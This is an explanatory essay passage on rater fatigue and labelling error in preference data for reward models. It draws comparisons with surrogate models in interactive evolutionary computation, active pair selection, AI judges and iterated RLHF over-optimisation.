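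How often people contradict their own earlier choices gives a rough idea of how much disagreement to expect from error alone. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices. One simple explanation is that everyone has a settled preference but records the wrong answer 20% of the time. They would then match their earlier choice when both labels were right (64%) or both were wrong (4%). Two people with identical tastes and this error rate would also agree 68% of the time, close to the rate for the experts in *GDPval*.

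The same error rate could account for the opposite verdicts in MultiPref. If two experts and two crowd workers all had the same tastes, the two groups would still reach opposite verdicts on about 11% of the pairs where each group was unanimous, leaving ties aside. Jha observed 9.2%. Real raters probably make fewer mistakes on those pairs, which tend to be clearer, so some of the 9.2% may still reflect a difference between experts and crowd workers.

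Dsouza and Kovatchev's participants also rated each answer separately, on a scale from one to five. The preferences implied by these ratings matched the same person's direct choices only 60% of the time, hardly more than the 59% agreement between two different people making direct choices. The change of format may have lowered the 60% figure, but it evidently also affected which pairs people disagreed about, because only about a quarter of the strongly disputed cases were the same in both formats. If the disputes came mainly from lasting differences in taste, more of them should have appeared in both.

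A developer could estimate how much differences in taste affect the labels by having raters repeat some of their own pairs and label some of each other's, in the same format and after the same delay. If they matched themselves 68% of the time and each other 67%, replacing one rater with another would hardly change the labels. If they matched each other only 55% of the time, the choice of rater would matter much more.

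## Would asking people for fewer judgements work better than rotation?

Asking for fewer judgements could save a developer far more money than rotating raters, but it doesn't make the remaining judgements more accurate, and it may make them harder. In interactive evolution, the main alternative to sharing the work is a surrogate model, which predicts what the user would choose so that the program can search further between questions. A reward model does much the same job, so AI developers already rely heavily on this remedy.

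### How a program can predict its user

The simplest predictors assume a user will like designs similar to those they have already rated highly. One system that Takagi describes scored 200 new designs by their distance from rated ones, then showed the user only the best ten. This let the program search a much larger population without giving the user more work than usual.

Candidates with similar codes don't always have similar appeal. Takagi points out that the eyebrows and mouth affect the impression a face makes much more than the hair and nose, but a simple distance weights every feature equally. A neural network can learn from the user's ratings which features matter, but it needs examples, and a user who gives up after ten or twenty generations may not provide enough.

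Estimating ratings by distance has another weakness, which *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, a University of Illinois patent, illustrates. Suppose higher numbers are better, and the user has rated 40, 42 and 45 at their true values. A program that averages the three nearest ratings will give 41 a score of 42.3, which puts it above 42. It will also never score a new design above 45, so it can't guide the search towards anything better than what the user has already seen.

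The patent covers a method that Llorà, Sastry and colleagues had presented at a conference in *Combating user fatigue in iGAs* (2005). The method learns from the user's choices between designs instead of from ratings. If the user prefers A to B and B to C, the program infers that A beats C without asking. It ranks each design by how many others it beats, directly or indirectly, and how many beat it. It then uses a support vector machine, a method for fitting a formula to examples, to predict the ranks. The program searches for designs that the formula scores highly and shows them to the user alongside some older ones.

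If the user later prefers C to A, the three choices form a loop and can't all be right, so the program discards the oldest. The patent suggests using such loops to detect fatigue, although a change of taste would produce them too.

In a test on strings of up to 32 ones and zeros, the method needed three to seven times fewer judgements than an ordinary interactive genetic algorithm. One person with no experience of these systems did all the runs, and the comparison was with a theoretical estimate, not with the same person using the ordinary version. In another test, people tuned a speech synthesiser, and two of 15 sessions ended with contradictions in the user's choices, an improvement on the ordinary method. But people who make fewer comparisons have fewer chances to contradict themselves, so the result doesn't show that they judged more carefully.

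*Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models* (Hornby and Bongard, 2012) also describes a model trained on choices between designs. In one example, the user picks two of the four designs on a screen. This gives four direct comparisons, and combining them with earlier choices gives four more. In a test with a simulated user, the system was up to 2.7 times faster than ordinary interactive evolution at drawing a square from four lines.

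Inferring extra comparisons can also multiply mistakes. In the same example, the user chose a new design, G, over an older one, C, which implies that G also beats three designs that C had beaten. If a tired user chose G by accident, the program might learn four wrong comparisons from that one mistake.

### Borrowing the tastes of earlier users

A predictor is least useful at the start of a session, when it has little data to learn from. In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation with Evaluation Characteristics of Multi-IEC Users*, Henmi, Iwashita and Takagi (2006) proposed using models of earlier users during this period. After each generation, the program compares the current user's ratings with those that ten stored models would have given, and uses the closest model until the program has learned the current user's tastes.

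In simulations, borrowing sped up the search when users had similar tastes, but could slow it down when they didn't. Henmi and colleagues then measured how much real people's ratings differed. For each of several tasks, ten or eleven people rated 15 designs on a five-point scale.

| What people judged | Typical difference between two people |
|---|---|
| Designs for tiny machines | 1.1 points |
| Lighting for a film heroine | 1.5 points |
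| How cool a logo was | 1.8 points |
| How desirable a logo was | 1.9 points |

They concluded that borrowing could help with the machines and the lighting, but not with the logos. Two people picking among the five scores at random would typically differ by about 2 points, so another person's opinion of a logo was hardly better than a guess. The study measured differences in taste, and nobody in it used a borrowed model to evolve a design.

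### Fewer choices, but how much less work?

Quiroz and colleagues needed 20 picks instead of 200 ratings because they used fitness interpolation, which predicts a string's score by counting the positions where it matches the user's latest pick. The prediction is quite crude. If the user picks a string with 60 ones, a copy of it scores 100, while the ideal string, with 100 ones, scores only 60 because it matches the pick in 60 places. The search still improves because the user keeps picking better strings for the others to be compared with.

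Quiroz and colleagues found that reusing each pick for longer helps only up to a point. When the display showed the nine best strings, the final score was 76.3 if each pick guided five generations, but 74.6 if it guided 20. Showing a varied set instead avoided this drop and reached 79.0. Asking the user to name the worst string as well as the best lowered that score to 69.6, so collecting more judgements doesn't always help.

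*Fitness Interpolation in Interactive Genetic Algorithms*, a companion paper by Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, defines user fatigue as the number of choices the user has to make. By that definition, asking for fewer choices always reduces fatigue, even if each choice becomes harder.

A program can also reduce the number of clicks, though people still have to look at just as many items. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, had people promote, demote or leave alone a series of designs for tiny machines. Their program filled in its prediction for each design, and users only had to correct the mistakes. In nine sessions with six people, its predictions were right 77% of the time and cut the number of clicks by 51%. The reduction was about 60% for people with experience of the field and 35% for the others.

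Users still had to examine every design, and Kamalian and colleagues suspect that some hesitated to overrule the program. Its predictions matched many users' judgements better than they matched the ratings used to tune it, as one would expect if people were deferring to it. Showing raters an AI system's preferred answer could have the same effect and push them all in the same direction.

Direct tests of fatigue have been disappointing. The display in predicted order did not make the work significantly less tiring. Takagi also describes a method that fits a curve to the ratings to guess where the best design lies. It sped up the search on seven mathematical test functions, but people using it to draw faces did not report significantly less fatigue.

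### The reward model as a surrogate

Christiano and colleagues' *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a loop similar to interactive evolution. People compare short segments of an AI system's behaviour, and the system keeps training on a reward model's predictions while the judging continues.

Asking people for fewer judgements saves them a great deal of work. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, people may need to give feedback on as little as 1% of the system's actions. Asking a person to approve every action would be like asking an interactive evolution user to rate every design in a population of thousands.

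Hornby and Bongard's model closely resembles a reward model. One version took two designs and predicted which the user would prefer, and another scored each design. A reward model combines both approaches, because it scores answers one at a time but learns to score them from comparisons.

Most surrogates in interactive evolution learn from the person they serve. A reward model applies its raters' tastes to other people, so it is more like the borrowed models in Henmi and colleagues' study. It should work better for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a program runs, than for questions like which logo is better.

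### Which pairs are worth asking about?

Developers can reduce the number of labels further by choosing pairs carefully. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends pairs that are nearly tied, on the grounds that they are the most ambiguous and so the most informative.

The Bradley–Terry formula partly supports this. If careful raters prefer the better answer with probability p, the information one label gives about the score gap is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a tie and 0.09 when p is 90%, so a label on the tied pair gives 2.8 times as much information.

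That advantage assumes raters are equally accurate on both pairs. If they accidentally reverse a fraction e of their labels on near ties, the information falls to 0.25 × (1 − 2e)². The table shows how many reversals it takes to cancel the advantage, assuming raters accidentally reverse no labels on the easier pair.

| Careful raters who prefer the better answer in the easier pair | Value of its label, compared with a near tie | Reversals on near ties that cancel their advantage |
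|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 7% |
| 90% | 36% | 20% |
| 95% | 19% | 28% |

A rater who guesses on 40% of the near ties reverses 20% of the near-tie labels, which makes them no more useful than labels on the 90% pair. If a near tie takes more than 2.8 times as long to judge, the 90% pair gives more information per minute even if the rater makes no mistakes.

Hard pairs may also tire raters faster. The University of Illinois' *Active Interactive Genetic Algorithms*, a summary of the patented method, says that judging similar designs can cause frustration and inconsistent choices, and the patent says that this adds to fatigue. Both claims are plausible, but neither document gives a measurement. A developer could check by randomly assigning raters to an hour of near ties or an hour of easy pairs, then giving everyone the same test pairs. This would separate the tiredness that hard pairs cause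 from the mistakes people make on them anyway.

Selection would save less if hard pairs tired raters faster. In the earlier invented example, the error rate rose by 0.1 percentage points with each label. If it rose by 0.2 points on hard pairs, raters would need shorter turns, and the extra breaks would offset some of the saving. The problem would grow as models improved, because more of the available pairs would be close in quality.

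A better strategy may be to ask about pairs where the reward model's predictions are unreliable, which aren't always the close ones. If two reward models both give answer A a 50% chance of winning, they both predict a tie, and another label may not improve them much. If one gives A a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, at least one is badly wrong, and a label will help to show which. A person might find that pair easy to judge. The 2017 system used this kind of disagreement to choose its questions.

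*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) goes further and favours pairs in which one answer is probably much better. For each prompt, 30 language models write answers, and a reward model estimates each answer's score and how uncertain that score is. One of the paper's methods picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. If two answers score 2 ± 1 and 0 ± 1, the gap could be as large as 4. The method would choose this pair over one with scores of 2.5 ± 0.2 and 0 ± 0.2, where the gap is at most 2.9.

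The resulting datasets matched or beat conventionally built ones with as little as a sixth of the labels. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that dropping pairs with small gaps improved reward models. Knowing exactly how two nearly equal answers compare may not be very useful for training. Pairs with large gaps should also be easier for people to judge, but an AI judge did the labelling here, so the study provides no evidence about human fatigue or error.

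Selecting which pairs to label doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares choosing pairs by the models' uncertainty with choosing them at random, for the same number of labels, and finds random choice hard to beat. One possible reason is that strong language models already produce a good range of answers, so a random pair is often informative enough. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), one algorithm did much worse with selected pairs than with random ones on two of 12 simulated control tasks.

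That paper's main experiments use labels from a program that applies one consistent standard. It also tests labels from a crowd, which it suggests may mix several sets of preferences that are hard for the algorithms to capture. With human raters, two reward models might rank a pair differently because the raters themselves disagree, and asking for another judgement would not resolve that disagreement.

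### Leaving some pairs to AI judges

Another way to reduce human labelling is to have an AI label some of the pairs. In *CoAct* (2026), the language model labels some comparisons itself and an outside judge labels a selected set. If that judge is a person, the model acts like a surrogate in interactive evolution, which evaluates most of the population so that the user sees only a few designs.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs and sends people only the 2,000 that an AI judge is least confident about. People then make 80% fewer judgements, but the remaining pairs are probably the hardest, so raters lose the easy ones that might have given them some relief. Nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes either. If it wrongly favours the longer answer in 5% of the other 8,000 pairs, all 400 errors go into the dataset. Sending people a random 5% of those pairs would add 400 labels and uncover about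 20 of the errors, enough to reveal the pattern.

Some developers leave people out of this step. Melikidze and colleagues list Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 among the open models trained on preferences from AI judges. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 were trained on pairs that needed no judge. Their developers paired an answer from a large model with one from a small model of the same family, and assumed that the large model's answer was better.

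An AI judge doesn't get tired, but if one judge provides every label, its tendencies affect the whole dataset, as a single human rater's would. Checking whether those tendencies match what people want still takes some human judgements.

### When the predictor stops matching people

A surrogate model is most reliable for outputs like those it learned from. Training pushes a language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers unlike any that raters have seen. Past some point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Quiroz and colleagues' simulated search may have had a similar problem when it bred from the same pick for 20 generations, although they attribute the lower score to the population becoming too uniform too soon.

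The usual remedy is to collect fresh labels on the new answers and train the reward model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human raters. In each round, they used this model to label answers to 1,000 prompts, trained a much smaller reward model on the labels, and trained a language model on the smaller model's scores. They could then check whether the large reward model also scored the language model's answers highly.

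In the first round, scores collapsed and became negative once the language model had moved a long way from its starting version. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive even when the model had moved just as far. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained at the end.

Keeping the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the language model from its original version each round also worked best. A model that continued from the previous round's version failed to recover after over-optimising a second time.

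Developers therefore still need fresh judgements, but they can keep the old ones too. The simulated raters never tired and always applied the same standard, so the experiment didn't test whether keeping old labels still helps when raters' standards drift between rounds.

### Savings, slips and shared habits

On cost alone, asking for fewer labels looks much better than shortening turns. If Melikidze and colleagues' best result held for human raters, a dataset of 100,000 one-minute labels would shrink to about 16,700. At $50 an hour, pay would fall from about $83,000 to $14,000, not counting the cost of generating extra answers to choose from. Shorter turns saved only about 15% in the earlier example, which used invented error rates.

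Whether asking for fewer judgements also reduces fatigue depends on how the developer divides the remaining work. A hundred raters who would have made 1,000 labels each could now make 167 each. But the developer could instead hire 17 people to make nearly 1,000 labels each, in the same long turns as before, which would make the dataset cheaper but leave those raters just as tired.

Random mistakes also matter more in a small dataset. With a sixth as many labels, chance variation in an average is about 2.4 times as large, unless the selected pairs are informative enough to compensate. Rotation is meant to reduce the error rate, so it could be particularly useful for the few pairs that still go to people. Using both methods makes sense if the hard pairs prove tiring.

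Prediction can do the most harm when raters share a bias. In the earlier example, raters picked the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, so the reward model scored the longer answer slightly higher. If the developer then labels new pairs by choosing the answer with the higher score, the longer answer will win every time, other things being equal.

Rotation would reduce raters' habit of picking longer answers only to the extent that fatigue causes it. If rested raters still picked the longer answer 55% of the time, the reward model would still score it higher, and it would still win every automatic label. The developer could avoid turning a 55% preference into a 100% one by keeping the predicted probabilities instead of converting them to definite winners, but the original bias would remain. To correct that bias, the developer would need labels from people who don't share the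 habit, or instructions that stop raters from rewarding length.
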